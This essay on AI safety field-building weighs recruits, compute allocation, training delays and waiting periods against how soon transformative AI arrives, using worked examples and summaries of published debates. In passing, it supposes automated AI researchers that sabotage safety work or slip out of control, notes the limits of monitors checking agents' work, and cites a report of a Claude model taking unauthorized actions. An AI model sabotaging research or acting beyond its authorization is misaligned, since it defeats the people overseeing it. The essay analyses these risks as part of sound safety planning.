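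The example assumes that 50,000 automated safety researchers arrive half a year before TAI, so it matters whether AI speeds up safety research or capability research first. The forecaster describes one possible future in which capability research becomes ten times as fast in 2030 and safety research catches up only in 2032. Dangerous systems could then arrive before AI has done much safety research, and humans would have done most of the useful work. In that case, the earlier exchange rates are a better guide than the example.

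### Why a late month could be worth less

Even if the AI researchers arrive in time, someone has to check their work. Suppose each person can check ten researcher-years of AI work in a year, and unchecked work is worthless. The field's 1,100 people could then use only 11,000 of the 50,000 AI researchers, and a late month would contain 917 useful researcher-years instead of 4,167. A recruit would also be worth more, because half a year of checking would make 5 researcher-years of AI work usable, on top of the 3 from earlier research. Together, these changes reduce the value of a late month from 1,390 recruits to about 115.

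AI systems can do some of the checking. At Anthropic, according to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. But those monitors look for dangerous actions, which are probably easier to recognise than a subtle mistake in an argument about alignment.

Some research takes a fixed amount of time no matter how many researchers work on it. If a project needs three two-month training runs, and each run depends on the results of the one before, it takes six months. This can make a late month more valuable, since losing the sixth month means losing the third run.

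Researchers also get in each other's way, so 50,000 of them may achieve much less than 45 times what 1,100 would. The table applies the returns exponent λ to both periods of the example.

| λ | Share of progress before automation | Recruits equal to an early month | Recruits equal to a late month |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12% | 31 | 1,390 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 61 | 410 |
| 0.2 | 74% | 150 | 330 |

When λ is 0.2, people make three quarters of the progress, and a late month is worth only about twice as much as an early one. A late month is still worth hundreds of recruits, because a low λ reduces the value of each recruit too.

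AI systems might avoid some of this crowding by working faster instead of in larger numbers, but their experiments would still need time and chips. Anthropic's staff reported that its Mythos model made them four times as productive. The company once estimated that this boost would have to be roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold, before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess, that progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast.

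If progress is proportional to some power of speed, Redwood's guess corresponds to an exponent of about 0.43 and Anthropic's estimate to about 0.19, close to the last two rows of the table. METR's finding fits Redwood's guess better, unless AI had already made Anthropic's staff dozens of times as productive by October. Both exponents are for AI progress in general. Safety research may benefit more from faster work, because less of it needs large amounts of compute.

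A more serious objection is that the AI systems doing the research may themselves be misaligned. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI develops its successors and only compute limits the pace. Rare cases of misalignment could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

If there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI systems sabotage the safety work so that it achieves nothing, the expected value of a late month falls from 4,167 researcher-years to 2,917. It falls further if people believe false results from the sabotaged work. A late month also leaves dangerous systems running for longer.

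This objection makes early human work more valuable, because people have to make the first automated researchers trustworthy before relying on them. In the example, a one-percentage-point higher chance of the AI systems doing sound work is worth 250 researcher-years, as much as 83 recruits would contribute through their own research.

### Deciding what the AI works on

Early researchers can also influence what the AI systems do. The forum post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even work with no hope of practical use for decades can be valuable if AI arrives soon, because people can give their unfinished ideas to AI systems to complete. Without such ideas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The post is about subjects such as decision theory, which studies how a rational agent should choose. Interpretability, which studies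 what happens inside a model, is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

Suppose the AI systems in the example would achieve only half as much without the early field's ideas and preparation. The early field would then deserve credit for 12,500 of the AI systems' researcher-years as well as its own 3,300, or 4.8 researcher-years for every year someone worked. An average recruit would add 14 researcher-years instead of 3, and a late month would be worth about 290 recruits. The next recruit would probably add less than the average, since the most important ideas need to be written down only once.

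One commenter thought that short timelines still make long-term theory about ten times less useful. It takes time away from work on existing models or policy, and a mistaken theory could mislead the AI systems doing alignment research. The commenter also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. The warning is fair, but it applies less to other preparation, such as writing clear research proposals or building tests that show whether an alignment method works.

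Another commenter concluded that researchers should postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering easy. The commenter also advised them to build a reputation and good relations with AI companies, which may want experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents.

Checking, crowding and preparation each reduce the value of a late month from 1,390 recruits to between 115 and 410. At those rates, losing two weeks of automated research cancels the work of about 50 to 190 recruits. With only one of these adjustments, the campaign that recruits 50 people would roughly break even at best, but it could produce a net gain if several apply at once.

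### From people to compute

AI researchers run on chips, so their number depends on how companies use their compute. To extend the invented example, suppose AI companies have enough compute to run the equivalent of a million researchers and use 5 per cent of it for safety, which gives the 50,000. Moving one more percentage point to safety adds 10,000 AI researchers, who do 5,000 researcher-years of work in half a year. That is more than 1,100 people do in three years, and matching it in the same three years would take about 1,670 recruits.

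In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute, and research driven by AI used about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautions that the 6 per cent doesn't measure its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. That caveat will matter less as AI does more of the safety research, because running the AI researchers will itself take compute.

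Readers of the post on long-horizon research disagreed about whether people outside the AI companies could take part. One expected at least one company to keep selling access to its best models, which would let anyone direct AI systems that do research. Another replied that a company able to automate its own research would keep most of its compute for itself. A third noted that when progress is very fast, a model released 90 days late may be far weaker than the one the company uses internally. If the last two are right, the most useful recruits may be those who can influence how the companies use their compute.

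### Who gives up the compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Li Gan uses the takeoff model described earlier to examine where more safety compute should come from. Safety research starts with 5 per cent of a company's compute, so any extra has to come from the 50 per cent that goes to capability research or the 45 per cent that goes to customers.

If the company takes the compute for AI alignment research from customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date, but customers get less service in the meantime. If the company takes it from capability research, capabilities advance more slowly, and safety researchers have more time before each new level. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that the company can give them once it no longer needs capability research.

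Gan limits customers' loss to 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The table shows what a company can achieve within that limit if it takes compute only from customers.

| Plan | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 58% |
| Most of the increase early | Over a third at first, back to 5% halfway up the capability index | 51% |

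Spending early works better because the knowledge protects against all the later danger, and because customers lose less while the models are weak and the company has few chips. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the early plan lowers it to 14 per cent.

By Gan's equations, the early plan lowers the risk as much as a pause of about eight months at the start of the takeoff period, without delaying any capability. If new researchers sped up learning in the same way as compute, matching even the constant increase would require recruiting about 2,150 people, nearly tripling a field of 1,100.

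Taking compute from capability research lowers the hazard by 25 per cent more than taking the same amount from customers, because the resulting delay gives extra time. Whether that justifies the delay depends on how much compute customers can use after the takeoff period. It is better to take the next unit of safety compute from customers if they can use more than 63.5 per cent of the company's compute, and from capability research if they can use less.

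If customers could use the 95 per cent of compute left after safety research, finishing late would deprive them of a lot of service. For the same loss of service, taking compute from capability research would then lower the hazard by about a quarter less than taking it from customers. If customers could never use more than their original 45 per cent, they would lose much less service from a late finish, and taking compute from capability research would lower the hazard by about a third more than taking it from customers.

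The 63.5 per cent threshold applies only to Gan's main scenario. If capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of the compute, it is the better place to take compute from, however much customers can use, because a small cut then causes less delay. Anthropic may be in this position. Its accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64 per cent.

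The answer also changes with the size of the sacrifice. Once customers give up more than about 30 per cent of their service, each further cut hurts them so much that capability research becomes the better source in the main scenario too.

Gan's case for spending early depends on the model's constant rate of learning. If better AI systems are also better at safety research, a company has a reason to save some of its safety compute for later. In the model, that reason can outweigh the advantages of spending early only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the takeoff period. A tenfold gain, like the one Gan assumes for capability research, would exceed that threshold, but it might still come too late to make up for having learned less before the danger began.

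## How far an action moves the date

The campaign in the example brings TAI forward by two weeks, but that figure has been an assumption so far. To estimate it for a real action, start with how much the action adds to the effort going into AI. A simple formula multiplies four numbers:

date shift = duration of the extra effort × proportional increase in effort × returns to effort × share that wouldn't have happened anyway

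Suppose a campaign leads investors to put 1 per cent more money into AI for a year. If the returns to effort are 0.5, this speeds up progress by half a per cent. If half of the money would have gone into AI anyway, the campaign brings TAI forward by 365 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.9 days. On the same assumptions, a campaign would have to raise investment by about 15 per cent for a year to bring TAI forward by two weeks.

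The formula also assumes that AI advances at a steady pace. Suppose progress just before TAI is four times as fast as it is now. If it sped up because investment and chip production grew on their own schedule, a one-day head start now makes TAI arrive only six hours earlier. If it sped up because AI systems were improving AI, the head start also brings the acceleration forward, and TAI arrives a full day earlier.

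How far an action moves the date also depends on the milestone. Extra spending on chatbots might bring better chatbots forward by months but hardly affect the date of TAI.

### The argument about ChatGPT

The best-known attempt to estimate a date shift is an argument from early 2023 between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended that work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

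OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only thing that distinguished ChatGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and Habryka guessed this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

Christiano found the figure unreasonable. Many other things had also affected investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders and the success of earlier models. If each had an effect that large, he argued, together they would add up to far more than investment could plausibly have varied.

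Habryka and Christiano were using different definitions of AI investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200–500 billion, including what companies like Google and Microsoft spent internally. He thought the total could vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on how well AI products did. By that estimate, products accounted for $50–125 billion of the variation. ChatGPT's share would be $10 billion, or 8 to 20 per cent of that, which seemed fair for the most successful AI product so far. Once Christiano understood the broader definition, he accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2 to 5 per cent.

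A reader thought Habryka's total was much too high, and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. Habryka had checked the $10 billion by treating it as a share of the total, so the same reasoning with a smaller total gives a smaller effect in dollars but the same 2 to 5 per cent, and the date shift depends on the percentage.

Christiano and Habryka agreed on the percentage but still disagreed about the date. Christiano guessed that raising investment by 2 to 5 per cent would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that all the effects of the ChatGPT release together would bring it forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

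Part of the gap arose because Habryka thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, and would therefore speed it up three to five times as much as other AI investment. With that multiplier, $10 billion has the effect of $30–50 billion, or 6 to 25 per cent of the total. If progress is proportional to investment and the increase lasts a year, AGI arrives 3 to 13 weeks earlier. Habryka's estimate was higher still because of a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense, and because the first investments might attract others.

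They also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought people had failed to notice how good language models had become, and would have noticed by the time OpenAI released GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT attracted an extra $10 billion of investment a year, and GPT-4 would have done the same, ChatGPT added only about $3 billion. Christiano therefore preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long.

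Habryka replied that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. (The gap was about two and a half years, which strengthens Habryka's case.) Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something just as good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

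Habryka credited RLHF itself with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would come to 4 to 8 weeks or more. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because anyone could easily talk to it, and that training it on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

OpenAI trained one version of its model to imitate highly rated answers and a later version with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed only a modest improvement, but a reader who had tried the earlier version found ChatGPT much better at conversation. OpenAI might also have changed the training data between versions, so neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF.

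Then Microsoft released a chatbot, Sydney, that it had apparently trained without RLHF. Habryka thought Sydney behaved too badly to be commercially viable, and took this as evidence that RLHF had mattered a lot. Another reader thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

The underlying disagreement was about what determines the course of a technology. Christiano thinks it depends mostly on fundamentals, such as which methods work, so someone else will soon do what one person leaves undone. Habryka thinks it depends more on chance and on particular decisions. Christiano did concede that the effects of independent events partly cancel, so a hundred events that each move investment by $10 billion up or down typically move the total by about $100 billion, not $1,000 billion. Many events could therefore each be as important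 as Habryka thought ChatGPT was.

Christiano seems right that the estimate should be much lower, because much of the investment would probably have come within a year or so anyway. But Habryka's multiplier is also plausible, and Christiano was judging the effects of work he had helped to start. The top of one range is half the bottom of the other, so their estimates are closer than their argument makes them seem. Both thought that drawing more companies and people into AI might matter more than the date.

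By Christiano's figures, a recruitment campaign that brought TAI forward by two weeks would affect timelines about as much as the release of ChatGPT did. Few campaigns could do that without reaching someone who goes on to found or fund a leading AI company.

The effect of one person's research is usually smaller. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI closer by several days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of three or four years is three or four days. He also expected that slower growth in AI spending at the time would lead to faster growth later, which would cancel part of any delay.

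### A six-week delay

Forecasters used a simulation of AI development to estimate the effect of a deliberate delay at Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic aimed to improve the model's alignment and make its weights (the numbers that define it) harder to steal. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

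In the AI Futures Project's model, the six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, so Anthropic would make up about 95 per cent of the lost time. Lifland thinks the estimated delay is slightly too low.

Most of the lost time is recoverable because only pretraining stops. Researchers can keep testing ideas on small models, with help from the models Anthropic already has, and use what they learn when pretraining starts in January. In a footnote quoted by Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Amodei acknowledges this but expects smaller-scale research to make up only "some (but far from all) of the delay".

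Amodei and the forecasters could both be right if they mean different milestones. The next Claude model could come out a month late, while a much more dangerous model, several generations later, could still arrive almost on time.

The delay could also be shorter than six weeks. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining new models and would have spent the time on the later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought that, after such a public statement, an employee would expose a fake pause. Nobody outside the company can tell when pretraining would have started without the pause, the same difficulty Christiano and Habryka had with ChatGPT.

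How far a delay moves the date also depends on what Anthropic's rivals do. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the closer they are, the more likely it is that another company develops dangerous capabilities first, in which case the delay hardly affects when the danger starts. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship model, which makes an industry-wide delay somewhat more likely.

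### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei also proposed a law requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much these waiting periods would delay the full automation of AI research and development, and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence. The last column multiplies each delay by the 1,100 people in the safety field.

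| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Researcher-years gained |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 14 days | Automated AI research | 2 weeks | 42 |
| 14 days | Nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 84 |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | 112 |
| 60–90 days | Automated AI research | 2 months | 180 |
| 60–90 days | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 320–460 |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | 380 |

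The figures differ between milestones because the lost time accumulates, so later milestones move further. Suppose better models normally double the speed of AI research every four months. If researchers always have to use models that are two months old, the doubling time rises to a little over five months. Progress that would have taken five months then takes six and a half, and progress that would have taken ten months takes thirteen.

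Allowing for this, the two sets of estimates agree well. But Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their result is not independent evidence that the model is right. Lifland says the uncertainty around the medians is high.

A simpler calculation gives a longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that AI needs six more generations of models once it starts to improve itself. If each generation arrived 14 days late, the total delay would be 84 days, more than twice the 37 days in the table. The simulation gives a shorter delay because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

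Häggström thinks the 14 days are hopelessly inadequate, and compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Gould and Bostock point out that even the 60-day wait would gain far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in his first essay on the subject. At their rate of about two days of delay per day of waiting, gaining a year would require waiting roughly six months.

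A 14-day wait still moves the date much more than a six-week postponement of pretraining, because it applies to each new model and keeps researchers from using the best one just as progress is speeding up. The postponement happens only once, and researchers still have the same models to help them.

The AI Futures Project's figures for the 60-to-90-day wait assume a strict rule that starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might be able to use a series of small upgrades without waiting.

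The length of the delay also depends on when the waiting period starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, notes that it could start with the first saved version of a model, the final one, or any version similar enough to the one the company ends up using. If it starts with a similar enough version saved 30 days before training ends, a 60-day wait delays use of the finished model by only 30 days, and a 14-day wait doesn't delay it at all.

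The rule preferred in that post would apply to each saved version separately. The company would register a digital fingerprint of the version with an auditor and could use it only for safety testing until the period ended. Training would continue in the meantime. Blocking training as well would probably cause a longer delay, but it would give companies a reason to save fewer versions for testing.

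### Six weeks or 100 people

In the same essay, Rojas reports, Amodei also says that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Deutscher gives the same figure. Dozens of others had already moved indefinitely to alignment and security in recent months.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, in an earlier temporary move, about 150 product engineers joined the security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each reassigned team could return to its old work once it met certain security criteria.

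The latest move allows a rare comparison between a delay and added staff at the same company. For a field of 1,100 researchers, a delay of two to three days adds 6 to 9 researcher-years. The 100 reassigned staff add about 100 researcher-years in their first year, which is 11 to 17 times as much, and they would match the delay's contribution in 22 to 33 days.

Crowding reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. With λ between 0.2 and 0.5, one more researcher-year adds 20 to 50 per cent as much as an average one, so the 100 count as 20 to 50, still well above 6 to 9. A larger head count makes the comparison close but doesn't reverse it. In a field of 3,000 people, two to three days add 16 to 25 researcher-years, and crowding reduces the new staff's contribution at least as much.

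The kind of work matters more. If only a quarter of the staff do alignment research, and newcomers produce 30 per cent as much as the average researcher in their first year, that year is worth 7.5 researcher-years before allowing for crowding, about the same as the delay. The 30 per cent is the student's assumption for new graduates and may be too low for experienced engineers. The other three quarters would also do useful work, especially if they made the model weights harder to steal, but counting researcher-years doesn't show how much their work reduces the risk.

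Moving these people also takes them away from capabilities work. If 30,000 people contribute equally to AI progress, removing 100 of them for a year delays TAI by 1.2 days, which gives the safety field another 4 researcher-years. If only 3,000 people are at the frontier, the delay is 12 days and the field gains 37 researcher-years. In that case, moving the staff would delay TAI at least four times as long as postponing pretraining delays dangerous capabilities.

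The upper figure is probably too high because progress also depends on compute, Anthropic can hire replacements, and AI systems now write most of its code. Some of the pretraining staff would also have had less to do while pretraining was on hold. But even a shift of a day or two would be about as large as the estimated effect of the six-week delay, so counting only the staff's safety work undervalues the move.

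Other companies might copy either measure. Amodei says companies become much more interested in a safety practice when people who turned them down say it was why they chose Anthropic. If two rivals of similar size each moved 100 people, the direct gain would triple. Amodei also admits that a company in the lead has more of this influence, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He gives no estimate of that speedup, which could easily be larger than a shift of two or three days.

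The comparison also uses the field's present size to calculate what the two or three days are worth. If those days came while AI systems were doing the work of 50,000 safety researchers, as in the earlier invented example, they would add 270 to 410 researcher-years, more than the staff contribute in two years. But postponing pretraining probably delays those AI systems too, so most of the extra time would come before the systems arrive.

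## A full account for early field-building

From the early 2000s, a small group of people warned that advanced AI might be dangerous and recruited others to work on the problem. They built a research field and changed how some AI companies operate. They may also have brought TAI forward, supplied the companies with staff and helped to start a race between them. A single formula can weigh these effects against each other.

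### The formula

Measured in researcher-years, the net benefit of early field-building is

*n*(1 − *c*)*M* + *P* − *R* − (1 + *k*) × *N* × (*a* + *ncd*)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | Number of early recruits |
| *c* | Share of them who go into capability work |
| *M* | Field-growth multiplier: researcher-years that each of the others eventually brings about |
| *P* | Changed practice inside AI companies, in researcher-years |
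| *R* | Harm from sharper competition, apart from its effect on the date, in researcher-years |
| *k* | Value of the preparation in an extra year, relative to the research |
| *N* | Size of the safety field when TAI arrives |
| *a* | Years by which advocacy brings TAI forward by attracting attention and money |
| *d* | Years by which each capability recruit brings TAI forward |

The first two terms are the benefits. The last term is the loss from a shorter timeline, counting both the research and the preparation that people would have done with the extra time. Someone who thinks waiting is harmful can lower *k* to account for that. *P* should include only changes that the recruits' own research doesn't already cover, such as a company moving its existing engineers to safety.

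### Twenty early recruits

In the earlier example, a field starts with 50 people and grows at a rate of 0.25 for 15 years, reaching 2,126. If advocates recruit 20 more people at the start and those recruits compound fully, each adds 166 researcher-years, for a total of about 3,320. Losing a year at the end removes 2,126 researcher-years, so the recruits make up for about 19 months of acceleration. If they don't compound, they add only 300 researcher-years and make up for about 7 weeks.

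The table shows how this break-even acceleration changes, including for recruits who compound at half the field's rate, the upper end of the range that seemed reasonable earlier. For capability work, the assumed ratio is ten capability researchers to one safety researcher.

| Change | Full compounding | Half the rate | No compounding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19 months | 5.0 months | 7.4 weeks |
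| Preparation is worth as much as research (*k* = 1) | 9 months | 2.5 months | 3.7 weeks |
| A quarter of recruits go into capability work | 14 months | 3.6 months | 5.3 weeks |
| Both | 7 months | 1.7 months | 2.6 weeks |

The 19-month figure is a little too high, because it comes from applying a marginal rate to a large change and leaves out the work that the recruits themselves lose when TAI comes sooner. An exact calculation gives 16 months. With crowding (λ between 0.2 and 0.5), the marginal figure falls to between 10 and 16 months for recruits who compound fully, and rises to between 9 and 11 weeks for those who don't.

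Nobody knows how much early advocacy accelerated AI, so the next table shows how many recruits would be needed to offset different amounts of acceleration. It assumes that *k* = 1 and that a quarter of the recruits work on capabilities.

| Acceleration | Full compounding | Half the rate | No compounding | Verdict on 20 recruits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 | 5 | 16 | Net benefit in every case |
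| 2 months | 6 | 23 | 67 | Net benefit only with full compounding |
| 6 months | 18 | 69 | 202 | Barely a net benefit, with full compounding |
| 1 year | 37 | 138 | 405 | Net harm in every case |

The remaining two terms could change these conclusions. If early recruits persuade AI companies to move 100 engineers to safety work for three years, that adds 300 researcher-years, as much as all 20 recruits contribute if they don't compound. But the field does about 8,300 researcher-years of work over the whole period, so if competition makes companies ignore one twentieth of the results, the loss is about 415 researcher-years.

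Competition between companies also affects when TAI arrives. If it makes AI progress 1 per cent faster for the whole 15 years, TAI arrives nearly two months early, and if it makes progress 5 per cent faster, almost nine months early. In most of these cases, 20 recruits could not make up for the larger loss.

### Recruits who build AI instead

Moving a quarter of the recruits into capability work lowers the break-even acceleration by a bit more than a quarter. Most of this reduction comes from the safety work those recruits don't do, and much less comes from the harm they do by speeding up AI.

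The reason, as in Zhang's argument about buying time, is that the capabilities field is larger than the safety field. If both fields grow at the same rate and recruits to either one compound equally, then with ten capability researchers per safety researcher, it takes ten capability recruits to cancel one safety recruit, or five if *k* is 1.

People who run or defend recruitment programmes have used similar numbers. In 2022, *Agrippa's Shortform* complained that far too many effective altruists were capability researchers, and paraphrased the AI researcher Richard Ngo as thinking it worthwhile to gain one safety researcher for every five capability researchers. In 2023, MATS estimated that one more median participant working on safety was worth five to ten more median capability researchers. It reasoned that most capability researchers do work, such as image generation, that doesn't bring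 dangerous AI closer, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve.

Someone from MATS has since raised that figure to perhaps 100, in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The comment also says that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capability jobs by eight to one. At that ratio, even if only ten capability recruits cancel out one safety recruit, the capability recruits undo little more than 1 per cent of the good that the safety recruits do.

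The ratio of eight to one is worse than the one in an earlier survey, which another commenter cites. In that survey, 78 per cent of alumni worked on alignment, either in jobs or independently, and 1.4 per cent worked on capabilities. The two figures may rest on different definitions, but people can also change jobs years after a programme ends, so early surveys probably understate *c*.

The calculation also treats every capability recruit as average, but one who founded a leading company could cancel the work of all the others. Few people were deliberately trying to build AGI in 2010, so the relevant capability field may have been hardly larger than the safety field. If the two were equal in size, five capability recruits would cancel the work of five of the other 15, and the break-even acceleration would fall to 9 months with full compounding or less than 4 weeks without it.

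It may also be hard to tell alignment researchers from capability researchers. Four years after the exchange with Agrippa, someone who had defended tolerance towards capability researchers wrote that Agrippa had been closer to the truth. They thought both should have asked whether alignment and capability research could be clearly separated.

### Christiano's argument from shares

In 2021, a reader asked Paul Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future and to explain what had gone wrong. In *AMA*, Christiano listed several possibilities in rough order of plausibility. The first was that he had crowded out people who would have done better alignment work, and the last was that he had sped up dangerous AI. Others included persuading people of false things and making irresponsible projects look respectable.

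He reasoned that even if he worked full time to advance AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work that would go undone if AI arrived sooner. He also wasn't trying to advance AI, so any effect would be a side effect. If alignment work achieved very little, its net effect could be negative, but its ineffectiveness would then be a more important reason for him to stop.

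This again compares the two fields' sizes. At Zhang's ratio of 100 to 1, the harm cancels the benefit only if one person's safety work advances capabilities as much as 100 average capability researchers do, or 50 if *k* is 1, and few people's work does that.

Christiano thought people who worry about side effects often greatly overestimate them, since changing the world a lot usually takes much deliberate effort. One reader replied that if safety researchers are right about AI, they probably know things about its future that most machine-learning researchers don't, and so could contribute as much to capabilities as a much larger group.

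Later events have supported the reply. In 2021, a person who believed that AGI was possible and knew roughly how it might come about was worth far more to an ambitious AI company than an average researcher. Christiano's argument is strong for ordinary safety research but much weaker for the few people who started companies, raised money for them or chose their direction, and those few could account for nearly all of *a*.

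### The case that the harm lasts

Critics of early field-building focus on those few people. In the 2026 essay *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj points out that people worried about AI helped develop several of the methods that made it powerful. Besides RLHF, they worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves as it gets larger. Companies could then spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training with much less risk of wasting the money. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whom the essay quotes, Dario Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer for one language model, while many colleagues at OpenAI doubted it would work.

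henryaj compares this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb possible and at first kept the idea from other scientists. Szilard pushed for an American bomb only when it seemed that Germany was building one. The essay suggests that people worried about AI should have begun with secrecy too, since it isn't obvious that anyone else was about to spend millions on training language models. But it admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

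*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) similarly charges that these researchers significantly sped up AI while justifying their choices with flawed arguments about safety.

A second argument is that early acceleration does more damage than it seems to at the time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that AI progress is exponential, so a small early push makes a large difference later. One of its defenders gives the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20 per cent a year to more than $12 billion after ten years.

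A critic in the comments answered that compounding doesn't change the date shift. If AI capabilities double every year and someone suddenly doubles them, TAI arrives one year early, whether the jump happened last year or 15 years ago. The shift is roughly how long everyone else would have taken to make the same progress. Similarly, the $2 billion grows sixfold, but if all AI investment grows at the same rate, its share of the total stays the same.

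The critic is right about a single push, but early pushes can still matter more for two reasons. First, a contribution of a given size saves more time when few people are working on the problem, because the others would have needed longer to match it. Second, some actions, such as founding a company that competes for staff and investors, change the speed of progress for years. The critics' case is most convincing for actions of this kind.

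*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that people should demand overwhelming evidence before advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. Money and prestige encourage such work, any group can do it without the others' consent, and many small accelerations add up if everyone excuses their own. The last point doesn't count against Christiano's argument, because the benefits add up too. The incentives are a better reason for suspicion, since a person who wants to work on powerful AI can easily choose a low value of *a*.

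### When the research itself does harm

So far, the first term of the formula has been positive. In 2022, Nathan Barnard described conditions under which it could be negative even if the research makes AI safer.

Companies hold back a system if it fails too often to be profitable, or if they think releasing it would kill them. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others, so companies accept more risk than they should. Safety research lowers the risk of a given system, but it can also lower it enough that a company releases a system it would otherwise have held back.

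Suppose a company will release a system if it believes the risk of catastrophe is below 10 per cent, and further research would cut that risk from 15 per cent to 8. If the company judges the risk correctly, it will release the system only if the research is done, so the research raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 8 per cent. If the company underestimates the risk and would have released the system anyway, the research lowers the chance from 15 per cent to 8. The research lowers the overall chance of catastrophe if the probability of a release without it is above 53 per cent.

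In Barnard's account, the outcome depends on how hard alignment is, how cautious the decision-makers are, and whether safety comes in degrees. If it comes in degrees, almost any research reduces the damage. If a system is either safe or fatal, research matters most when the odds of success are close to even. When alignment is very hard, a little more research hardly improves those odds, but it may fix the visible faults of weaker systems and convince companies that the next one is safe too.

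The kind of research also matters. AI companies have commercial reasons to stop their products from misbehaving, so outsiders who work on this may only replace what the companies would have done. Abstract theory is more likely to be work that no one would otherwise have done, because it earns little for anyone even though everyone benefits. But this can also make its worst case worse, if the theory removes the last obstacle to selling an unsafe system.

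Barnard doesn't put numbers on any of this. Competition makes the worst case less likely, because a company that fears losing a race will probably release its system anyway, and if it doesn't, a rival may. Critics blame early advocates for that same competition, among other harms. The model is still a good reason not to assume that every researcher-year helps.

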